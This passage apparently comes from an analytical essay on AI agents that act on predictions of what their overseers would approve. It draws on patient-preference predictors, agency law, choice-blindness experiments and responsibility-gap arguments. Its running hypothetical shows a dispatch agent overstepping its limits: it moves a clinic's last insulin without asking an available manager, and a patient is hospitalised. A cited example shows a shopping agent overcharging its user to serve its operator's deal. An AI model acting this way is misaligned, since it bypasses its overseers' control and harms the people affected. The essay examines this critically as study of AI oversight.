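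*Substituted judgment* is the standard that a relative or other surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) distinguishes the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, had she been able to, from the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A better predictor helps answer the question but does not support the moral claim.

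Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. If each question had two possible answers, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

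These results led Shalowitz and colleagues to doubt that accuracy can justify relying on surrogates. They suggested finding out whether involving relatives benefits patients or families in some other way. Clinicians still turn to relatives, perhaps because they value them for something besides accuracy, or perhaps because they have had no better predictor.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would most likely want. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, Rid and Wendler imagined three possible roles for the tool. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, set a default that applied unless a surrogate objected, or set a stronger default that could be overridden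 only for compelling reasons. A later proposal would have given an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

Critics objected that such a predictor uses the wrong kind of data, because a man's age and religion are not his reasons for refusing a ventilator, even if they correlate with refusing one. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model further trained on material specific to the patient, such as her emails, medical records and earlier treatment decisions.

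The P4 is still mostly a proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an early prototype of a similar system that was up to 70.6% accurate, which is about as good as a relative. It also cites a study that simulated 1,052 people from long interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. The paper rightly suggests that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the simulations did not get 85% of the answers right. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for instance, a simulation with this score would have matched 68% of their answers, which is the figure for relatives. Survey questions are also not much like decisions about life support.

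### The dispute over the personalised predictor

Some critics think that even a perfectly accurate prediction would not be enough to justify acting on it. One of them, Annoni, argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires some act of self-determination on her part. If matching her presumed values were enough, he says, a doctor could justifiably give a competent patient a placebo in secret whenever the doctor reasonably believed she would prefer it. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) replies that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different circumstances. If a patient can choose, her current choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines it. If she no longer can, following her former values respects her more than relying only on other people's view of what is good for her.

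Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no instructions, but they would rather developers use AI to help people write instructions. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who writes one makes a decision about her future care, whereas a prediction can only provide evidence about what she would decide.

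The defenders' reply to Annoni matters more to overseers than his criticism, because even the defenders do not claim that a prediction can replace the answer of a competent person who could simply be asked. The dispatch manager is awake, competent and in a meeting, so by their standard the agent should have asked her.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the P4. If a patient's messages and records show what she wanted, her family and doctors would do better to read them, because the model leaves out when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they don't show it, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, but its answer still reads as if it were based on her own views. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who for most of her life repeated her church's opposition to withdrawing life support but recently confided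 doubts to a friend. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani proposes that the AI instead search for relevant statements and quote them with their dates and sources, so that the family and doctors can weigh them.

The dilemma is less clear-cut than it seems, because evidence can be more or less relevant. Fifty remarks that are each weak evidence might together be fairly strong evidence, and a model could be better than a tired relative at combining them. But Alice's case has a close parallel in dispatch. Suppose the manager wrote to a colleague last month that no village clinic should ever run out of insulin. A predictor trained on 400 routine approvals could easily give that message almost no weight. A system that searched for her relevant statements would probably find it, and could show it to her deputy.

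Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, avoid the argument about autonomy. They grant, for the sake of argument, a very strong version of the objection to impersonal data, but point out that intensive care doctors often have to decide by the patient's best interests anyway. They argue that predictors could make those decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. This is a reasonable defence of the technology, but it changes the purpose of the prediction. The tool now helps find out what is good for the patient, and nobody needs to say that she made the choice. A distributor could similarly defend its agent by arguing that it allocates insulin well. The distributor would then have to show that this is true, and the manager's likely approval would be at most part of the evidence.

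It is also somewhat unclear what "she would have approved" means when a predictor aims at a person's values. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. They cite Enoch and share his example of a fear of needles. Enoch is less certain that deep values should always win. He imagines an unconscious believer who is deeply committed to refusing blood but who, if awake, would have given in and asked for it. He finds the case unclear and suspects that both the commitment and the hypothetical request count. A system that follows only the commitment may be serving the person well, but its developer should not claim that it did what she would have told it to do.

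### Who makes the value judgment

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that a P4 could "never assume the ethical responsibility inherent in a value judgment". They contrast it with software that helps doctors diagnose disease. A diagnosis can usually be shown to be right or wrong later, but no test can show whether ending a patient's treatment was what the patient would have wanted. Somebody has to make that decision and live with it. In their view, a language model cannot fully respect a patient's autonomy because only another autonomous person can.

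They do not think that keeping a relative involved solves the problem. If the model (the P4) were known to be more accurate than relatives, they doubt that relatives would ever feel able, or be allowed, to overrule it: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." Relatives would also be tempted to let it decide, because such decisions are painful and a machine makes them easier.

Earp and colleagues reply that they never proposed to let the model decide. Families could choose whether to consult it and would receive counselling on how to use its output, and hospital policies would keep doctors and relatives responsible for the decision. This deals with the complaint that a model cannot take responsibility, but it does less to answer the prediction that people will defer to the model. An anonymous reviewer of the article thought that even an optional P4 might put pressure on families.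 Earp and colleagues agree that this is a risk and recommend starting with small, controlled trials that measure the pressure.

Until someone runs such trials, we can only guess how far relatives would defer to the model. The accuracy reported so far gives them little reason to. The prototype is right 70.6% of the time and relatives 68%, and the two figures come from different studies, so there is no obvious case for letting it overrule a daughter. The worry that relatives will defer grows as the models improve. Starke and Jox, who are critics of the prototype, may be among the first to learn whether they do, since Earp and colleagues point out that the two helped to develop it.

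Defenders of the P4 can say that a human surrogate still decides, but the distributor cannot give that answer because no human decided about the insulin before it left. Even Rid and Wendler's strong default would have given a surrogate the chance to object before treatment began. The dispatch agent had more power than that default would allow, and in this respect it resembled the "autonomy algorithm". The agent's developer could copy the medical proposals by having it send its prediction, with the reasons for and against the transfer, to a deputy who then decides. That would use up some of the time that prediction was supposed to save.

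### Two differences between the patient and the overseer

The main reason to predict an unconscious patient's choice is that nobody can ask her, which also makes the predictions hard to check. Earp and colleagues note that she may die without regaining capacity, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people and imagined situations. An AI agent's overseer, by contrast, is usually only busy, so the developer can have the agent ask her about a random sample of real requests and compare her answers with its predictions. That leaves the developer with much less excuse for not knowing how often the agent is wrong, and less excuse for not having it ask her when the stakes are high.

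Suppose the overseer really is out of reach: the manager is on a flight, no deputy is on duty, and a patient at the hospital will die within hours unless the insulin arrives. This resembles the emergency room case, and the agent may well be right to send the insulin. The patient's need justifies sending it, and would do so just as strongly if the agent predicted that the manager would refuse out of a grudge against the hospital. Enoch's unconscious patients are different, because if they would have refused treatment out of deep conviction, that would count against treating them even if the treatment saved their lives.

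The doctors' decision affects the unconscious patient herself. If they predict her choice correctly, her life goes according to her own values, which is the good that hypothetical consent can secure on Enoch's account. An agent that correctly predicts the manager's choice instead treats a villager according to the manager's values. If anyone's hypothetical consent bears on whether the transfer wronged the villager, his does, and he would presumably have refused. His refusal would not have settled the matter, since one patient cannot have a veto over scarce insulin. On Stark's view, a rule for sharing it could be justified if everyone concerned had reason to accept it. But the distributor would then have to defend that rule to the villager, and the manager's likely answer would not be part of the defence.

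## Authority before the act and ratification after it

Lawyers, brokers and shop assistants often act in someone else's name without asking about each act. Agency law determines when an act by one person, the *agent*, counts as the act of another, the *principal*. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this law. Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, based on the principal's "manifestations" to him, that she wants him to take that action. A manifestation is something the principal says or does that expresses her wishes.

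An AI that acts on a predicted judgment seems to do much the same thing. To see how far the similarity goes, suppose a human clerk had the same information as the AI in the insulin case and made the same transfer. The distributor would be his principal, and the dispatch manager would speak for the distributor, because agents must also follow instructions from people the principal designates.

### The elements of actual authority

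The clerk has to believe that the manager wishes him to make the transfer, not just that she would say yes if he asked. He may be certain of her answer and still know that she wants to make these decisions herself. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a comment in the Restatement that denies authority to an agent who "does not reasonably believe that the principal has consented to its commission". The 94% in the insulin case is an estimate of the manager's answer to a question about stock, not of whether she is content for someone else to answer it.

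The belief must also be reasonable. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent who knows what the principal meant must go by that meaning. Otherwise he must understand her as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances he is aware of and his duty of loyalty to her. A clerk who can see that a transfer would take a clinic's last insulin must interpret his instructions with that in mind. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification, although asking too often defeats the purpose of having an agent. The rule doesn't set an acceptable percentage of risk, so a 6% risk of misreading the manager might be reasonable for a box of bandages but unreasonable for the insulin.

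Authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes at the time of acting. If the clerk reasonably misunderstands the manager, he has authority even though she would have refused. He has none if he guesses her wishes correctly but without good grounds. So the accuracy of a prediction, which developers usually measure, is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority.

Finally, the belief has to rest on the principal's own *manifestations*. Suppose the clerk had never dealt with this manager but knew that managers with her training approve nearly all such transfers. He could predict her answer well but would still have no authority. The data-sharing assistant that Wu and colleagues built relies partly on the answers of similar people. Those answers might help interpret something a user has said, but they can't replace it.

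Principals rarely spell everything out, so actual authority includes *implied authority*. Under section 2.02, this covers what the principal's manifestations imply and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an Open Casebook example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. An agent who buys books for someone may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that also sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. A court similarly held that a tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands over a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant probably has implied authority to pay $150 for a courier, even though other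 couriers charge $100 and $75.

Similarly, the clerk could book a refrigerated van without asking. Emptying a clinic's refrigerator is much harder to describe as incidental to supplying the hospital, because the distributor's objectives include supplying the clinic.

Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". This rule depends on a prediction of the principal's answer, but the prediction can only end authority, not create it. The grounds for predicting a refusal are also wider, because they need not be anything the principal expressed to the agent. News of a flooded road would be enough, and so might a message the manager sent to a colleague saying that no village clinic should ever run out of insulin, if the clerk had seen it. A developer who followed this pattern would have the software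 act only on a permission that someone had given, and would use the predictor mainly to make the software stop and ask when the permission seemed no longer to reflect what that person wanted.

### Past approvals and automatic approval

Whether the clerk had authority therefore depends largely on what the manager had expressed. Her 400 past decisions seem like they could count, because courts infer authority from conduct. In *Weisman v. Saetz*, a Massachusetts case from 1981, the court repeated the established rule that agency can follow from conduct showing that a principal "repeatedly acquiesced therein and adopted acts of the same kind". DeMott, in *Ratification*, similarly writes that under American law generally, a principal who knew of an agent's earlier acts and let them pass can create authority for later acts that fit the pattern.

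But acquiescence means that the agent acted and the principal did not object. In the manager's record, someone asked her each time and she answered, so it shows that she usually agrees but also that the practice was to ask. The clerk would have a stronger case if he had moved stock 400 times without asking while she read the reports and never complained.

The record that best trains a predictor is therefore different from the one that best establishes authority. Answered requests show what the overseer thinks about particular cases, so they are good training data, but they also suggest that she expects to be consulted. Her silence about past acts suggests that she doesn't need to be consulted, but it is poor training data because she may not have been paying attention. Either way, the authority would extend only to acts "of the same kind", and 400 decisions about ordinary restocking include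 nothing like the insulin transfer.

Turning on automatic approval is a much clearer manifestation. It doesn't have to mention every later act because, as DeMott explains, a principal can consent generally to what an agent does on her behalf. When the agent has a conflict of interest, section 8.06 also requires him to disclose the material facts, and the principal's consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A user who has switched on automatic approval has presumably agreed to purchases within her budget, but she hasn't agreed to pay more because of the company's deal.

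Someone who leaves a default alone expresses less assent than someone who switches a setting on. The manager would have expressed assent if the insulin software had shown her a screen explaining that it would act without her above 90%, and she had kept the setting. But if that threshold was on a settings page she never opened, she expressed no assent, and the software company made the choice. Automated approval is now the default for many users of Claude Code, and some of them may never have made a decision about it. Continuing to work after a clear notice is some evidence of assent, but weaker than choosing the mode.

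Suppose the manager did choose 90% deliberately. If she had told a human clerk to go ahead whenever he was 90% sure she would agree, he could reasonably apply this to bandages and antibiotics. He should hesitate to apply it to a clinic's last insulin unless she had considered such cases. If he also knew about the flood, his authority for this transfer would probably have lapsed. So he would have had authority for most of what he did that week, but probably not for the transfer that caused the harm.

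The distributor may still have to honour arrangements the clerk made with others. *Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of what the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. If the distributor had told a courier firm to accept orders from the dispatch desk, the distributor would have to pay for the delivery even if the clerk had exceeded his powers.

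None of this defeats the patient's claim. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes doing their assigned work. If the clerk was negligent, the distributor could not escape liability by showing that nobody had authorised that particular transfer. The clerk's authority mainly affects what he and the distributor owe each other, and whether it was really the manager who decided to leave such matters to him.

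### Software in the agent's place

The clerk could have authority because he is a person. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person consents, which software cannot do. The lawyer Zefang Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the AI's transfer order is more like a letter the distributor sent than an employee's act.

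Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. Desai and Riedl recount that in the resulting case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an AI authorised its conduct, and not to treat the AI as a legal person.

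Several writers want to use agency law anyway. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating it step by step as problems arise, on the grounds that nobody can design a complete set of rules in advance. Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong. In one example, a user tells an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which platform or what kind of deals to make. Kolt suggests building systems that are uncertain about their users' goals and so more likely to ask. But Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, will work on systems whose decisions are very fast and hard to interpret.

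Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to software because software does not fear penalties. A human agent who spends $150 when his limit was $100 may have to pay the extra $50 himself, which gives him a reason to be careful. Desai and Riedl propose that engineers instead treat the law as a specification, a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid. For example, they compare implied authority to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow people's values when instructions are incomplete.

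This approach seems promising for predicted judgments. A developer could have the software record which of the overseer's words or actions permitted each act. A confidence score would not count as an entry. In the insulin case, the record would have listed the 90% setting, and a reviewer could have seen that the setting was never meant for a clinic's last supply, or that nobody had asked the manager about it.

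Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. A district court blocked the assistant in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order because the user, with the assistant's help, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. That reasoning depended on the assistant running on the user's machine. Wu proposes judging access to computers by whose errand the software is running. The company behind the software would normally share the user's permission, but would lose it by using the access for its own purposes. This test is harder to apply when the assistant acts on a prediction. If a user asks for batteries, the assistant has an errand. If it orders a birthday present because it predicts that she would want one, it isn't serving the company's separate interests, but she hasn't given it an errand either.

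Critics argue that the legal roles don't fit AI systems at all. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, points out that a model takes instructions from the companies that train, host and adapt it as well as from the user, and that the developer's instructions can override the user's, so it is unclear who the principal is. Calling the AI a *subagent*, someone an agent appoints to help, does not solve the problem, because a subagent must put the principal's interests above the appointing agent's and must be personally liable. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service, which would bear full responsibility for what the AI does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for "shadow principals" but would rework the law rather than abandon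 it.

The critics' point is especially strong for automated approval, because the developer wrote some of the rules that decide which acts go ahead. If the company is treated as the agent, the test of actual authority can be applied again, but to a different belief. Nobody at the software company knew about the insulin, so nobody there believed that the manager wanted that transfer. At most, they could have believed that she wanted the software to make transfers of this general kind without asking. Her past approvals are little evidence that she wanted this, and the 94% figure is no evidence of it.

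### Approving the act afterwards

If the clerk had no authority, the distributor could still adopt the transfer later through *ratification*. DeMott describes this as the principal's one-sided expression of assent to be bound by an agent's earlier, unauthorised act. The act then has the same legal consequences as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Courts attach several conditions to ratification.

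The most important requirement for ratification is knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve" the acts with full knowledge of all relevant events. The American Law Institute summarises a case about unlawful advertising by text message, in which the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the sender's conduct. Four of them could not have ratified it, because the sender neither was their agent nor claimed to be. The fifth did have such a relationship with the sender, but it didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

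The approval must also be specific. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a case DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting this money, but the court held that it could not conclude this without further investigation of the facts, since nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the payment would ratify the settlement.

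A principal's silence alone is usually not enough to ratify an act, though it can be in some circumstances. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes that a principal who knows the material facts ratifies an act by approving it, trying to take advantage of it or waiting too long to object. Most legal systems prevent a principal from adopting only the attractive parts of a deal when this would affect the other side.

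When the manager comes out of her meeting and says "I would have approved it", she is making a claim about what she would have done. Ratifying the transfer would mean approving it now, and she could do this on the distributor's behalf only if the distributor had given her that power. She would also have to know that the clinic had no other insulin, that its next delivery was late and that a patient was in hospital. She would not learn enough from a notification that read "12 vials transferred". She also would not ratify anything by clicking "confirm all" under a weekly list of 300 transfers.

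Another problem with ratification is that the principal can wait to see how things turn out. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option that its holder can exercise after learning more. Courts limit ratification where it would be unfair to the other party to a deal. An overseer has a similar option with predicted judgments. She can say the AI predicted her judgment correctly if a transfer goes well, and deny that she ever agreed to it if someone gets hurt. The distributor could prevent this by having her state, before the software starts work, which kinds of acts she accepts as her own.

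Ratifying the transfer would also make it easier for the patient to claim against the distributor, and it would not excuse anyone in the way the distributor might hope. DeMott notes that those who rely on the doctrine in the United States are nearly always third parties, often seeking to hold an employer liable for an agent's wrongful act. Ratification would not give the patient a reason to accept what happened, and neither did the manager's hypothetical consent.

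### Taking responsibility by declaring it

Some philosophers have proposed a moral counterpart to ratification, in which a person becomes responsible for what a machine does by agreeing to be. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior military commander could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, as a condition of taking the post, for everything that autonomous weapons under her command might do. She could then be blamed and punished for their acts even if she had done nothing else to cause them. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to patients who accept the risks of an operation when they consent to it, and to people who take on new duties with a new job.

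Kiener criticised the proposal in 2022, arguing that blame implies fault and that a declaration can't create a fault that isn't there. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, blaming her would be inappropriate whatever she had promised. If she was careless, she is blameworthy with or without the declaration. The criminal law does sometimes punish people without proof of fault, but Kiener answers that such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas the commander might face punishment for a massacre. Giving her more choice about whether to accept this liability would make it fairer, but it would also make it less certain that anyone will be responsible.

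Kiener thinks, however, that people can make themselves *answerable* by declaration, even after the harm has occurred. They then owe the victim an explanation and perhaps an apology, help and steps to prevent a repetition. He argues mainly by analogy with promises. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in someone owing them an answer, and in being able to insist on it or waive it. If nobody owes them an answer, the harm is treated like a natural event. Only someone who took part in developing or using the system can meet this interest. An offer from an outsider could be insulting or draw attention away from the people who should answer. The offer is worth more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more her contribution mattered.

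Kiener argues that the victim's interest, however strong, does not create the duty by itself, because wanting someone to owe you something does not make them owe it. He adds that a declaration is useful even where a duty already exists, because it gives the victim a particular person to turn to. He accepts that people may not volunteer, so an organisation could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to justify than making blame a condition, since answering for something is a much lighter burden than being blamed for it.

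On this view, the manager can tell the patient that she will answer for the transfer. She can explain how the distributor uses the software and make sure he hears what changes as a result. But she can't make herself blameworthy for a decision she did not make, and saying she will answer for it doesn't release anyone else. She is also poorly placed to explain why the software gave this transfer a score of 94%, which the patient may want to know. A representative of the software company would be further from the event but could explain much more.

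Her declaration also cannot change what happened that afternoon. A court may treat a ratified act as if someone had authorised it earlier, because this helps settle who owes what, but morally she still did not decide. Her declaration is a new act, for which others can judge her. If she learns all the facts and declares without hesitation that leaving the clinic empty was fine, the patient may reasonably resent her for saying so, even though she had no part in the transfer.

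### What later endorsement proves

Experiments on *choice blindness* give reason to doubt that an overseer's approval after the fact is good evidence that the prediction was right, even if she has reviewed what the AI did. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 trials they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at most 26% of the switches. When they missed one, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

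Preferences between strangers' faces may be weak, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral and political opinions instead. They had 160 people mark how far they agreed with statements in a survey, on a clipboard that then secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime would now appear to have agreed that such monitoring should be forbidden. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

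The manager may examine the transfer more critically than the participants examined their answers, because she knows that the software acted without her, while they believed the answers were their own. This difference would shrink if the records listed automated decisions as "approved" under her name, since she could hardly remember which of several hundred transfers she had seen. The software may also explain its decision to her, and the experts in Anthropic's study of data analysis mostly repeated their agent's arguments.

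How much an endorsement proves depends on how often she would also endorse transfers she would have refused beforehand. Suppose she endorses every transfer she would have approved and, to invent a figure, 60% of those she would have refused. If there was a 94% chance that she would have approved the insulin transfer, her endorsement raises it only to about 96%. If the predictor is unreliable in such unusual cases and the real chance was 50%, her endorsement raises it to about 63%. The experiments suggest the true figure for transfers she would have refused could be well above zero.

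Once the manager knows that a patient is in hospital, she may also sincerely deny that she would have allowed a transfer that she would readily have approved that morning. A better test would be to show her the request as it looked before the transfer, without telling her what the AI did or what happened next. The distributor could also have an auditor test how reliable her endorsements are. The auditor could show her past cases with some of the AI's decisions secretly reversed, count how many of the reversed decisions she defends, and tell her about the reversals afterwards.

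## Whether anyone is responsible: the gap argument

The manager did not approve the insulin transfer, and nothing she says afterwards can make it her decision. That leaves the developer, the distributor and the software, and each has some defence. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist.

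### The argument from learning machines

According to Matthias, people ordinarily hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does if it works as its manual describes, because she knows from the manual what to expect. If it does something else, they hold the manufacturer responsible. This approach fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because nobody can describe in advance everything they will do. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

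Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Put together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

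1. It is just to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot control or foresee its particular acts.
3. The person who uses the machine cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not something that anyone can sensibly blame or punish.
5. There is no one else to blame.
6. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

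Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines and called for changes in moral practice and the law. Almost twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

For the insulin transfer, the argument becomes:

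1. It is just to blame someone for the patient's stay in hospital only if she had enough control over the transfer and could have foreseen it.
2. The overseer did not decide on the transfer or know about it.
3. The developer could not foresee this transfer.
4. The software is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame.
5. Nobody else controlled or foresaw the transfer.
6. So nobody is to blame.

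### A human who was available

Matthias assumes that nobody is available to check the machine's work. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects the idea of having a human expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it because, if every machine could have such an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The distributor did have an expert, who was only in a meeting, and the software could have messaged her.

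Matthias allows that supervision may also be impossible for economic reasons, and a manager who had to rule on every box of bandages might have no time for anything else. But transfers that take a clinic's last supply of a drug are presumably rare, and referring only those to her would have taken very little of her time. She lacked control that afternoon because of an earlier choice about when the software should refer a decision to her. Someone made that choice, or neglected to make it, and could have done otherwise, so it is harder here than in Matthias's examples to conclude that nobody is to blame.

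On the other hand, prediction gives people some new excuses. Unlike the robot dog, which learned to gallop from floors and carpets, the insulin software learned from the manager, so she and the developer can each blame the other. Having an overseer also makes it easier for the developer and the distributor to believe someone else is looking after safety.

### Foreseeing one harm and foreseeing some harms

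Nobody at the software company could have foreseen that this clinic would need its insulin that afternoon. But suppose the company's customers make 50,000 transfers a year that each score 94%. If the scores are well calibrated, the overseers would have refused about 3,000 of them. The company cannot tell which ones, but it can be practically certain there will be many, and it should expect some to hurt someone.

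Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he writes that a statistic about how often a machine performs well is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that the 94% does not show who is to blame for a single transfer. But the company chose one threshold for all transfers, and the overall figures are what one needs to judge that choice.

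*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that losing control does not excuse someone who knowingly took the risk. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel cannot steer, but he is responsible for injuring a cyclist because he knew this might happen when he got into the car. Similarly, an officer who gives a child soldier a gun is responsible if the child kills civilians. The chapter concludes that people who use autonomous weapons or self-driving cars are candidates for punishment when these kill someone, because they can foresee the kinds of accident that could result.

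This argument seems to apply too widely, since every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people. If knowingly taking a risk were enough for blame, Bernard Williams's lorry driver would be as much to blame as the driver with epilepsy. The second driver is more to blame because the risk was unreasonable. Blame here likewise depends on whether it was reasonable to let the software act at 90% with no exception for a clinic's last supplies. An exception would have been easy to add and the danger was fairly obvious, so someone was probably at fault. Who should have added it depends on what each party knew and could change.

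The premise that there is no one else to blame is also weak, because the distributor installed the software and knew which clinics it supplied. Perhaps no single employee knew about both the threshold and the clinic's stock, but this resembles the *problem of many hands*, which the handbook chapter distinguishes from a responsibility gap. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

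In a variant of the insulin case, nobody is at fault. Suppose the software has to ask before it takes a clinic's last supply of any drug, and both companies have tested this rule thoroughly. The clinic's stock list shows a second box of insulin, but a refrigerator failed an hour ago and ruined it. The software correctly predicts that the manager would approve the transfer, and a patient ends up in hospital even though everyone took reasonable care.

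Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can accept such cases. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and argue that this is tolerable if engineers have made failures as rare as technology allows and have minimised the risk to each person. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is unclear whether anyone can set such standards for unpredictable AI systems shaped by several companies.

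### Blaming the software

Most philosophers deny that present AI systems can be to blame, though their reasons depend on what they think blame is. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, it is pointless to hold something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it mentally or physically. Being able to suffer is not enough, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Gogoshin (2024) surveys other accounts in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, including one on which blaming someone means demanding that she show others proper regard, in the hope that she will see what she did and feel remorse. The insulin software's predictor turns a description of a transfer into a score, and engineers would correct it by retraining. An agent built on a language model could write a convincing apology, but the text alone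 would not show that it felt remorse.

The handbook chapter allows that a machine could one day be a fitting target of blame. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells, one by one, with microchips that do the same work. If the person would still feel pain, then a thing made of silicon can feel pain. At most, this shows that some possible machine could suffer, which has little bearing on stock-control software.

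Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a broader notion of moral agency in 2004. On their view, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause good or evil, even if it has no thoughts or feelings. They held that a program can be *accountable* for a harm without being *responsible* for it. Accountable means that the program is the source of the harm and that people may modify, disconnect or delete it, while responsible means that blame would be fitting. They therefore disagree with the majority less than it first appears, since nobody disputes that engineers may modify or switch off the insulin software, and doing so doesn't settle whom to blame.

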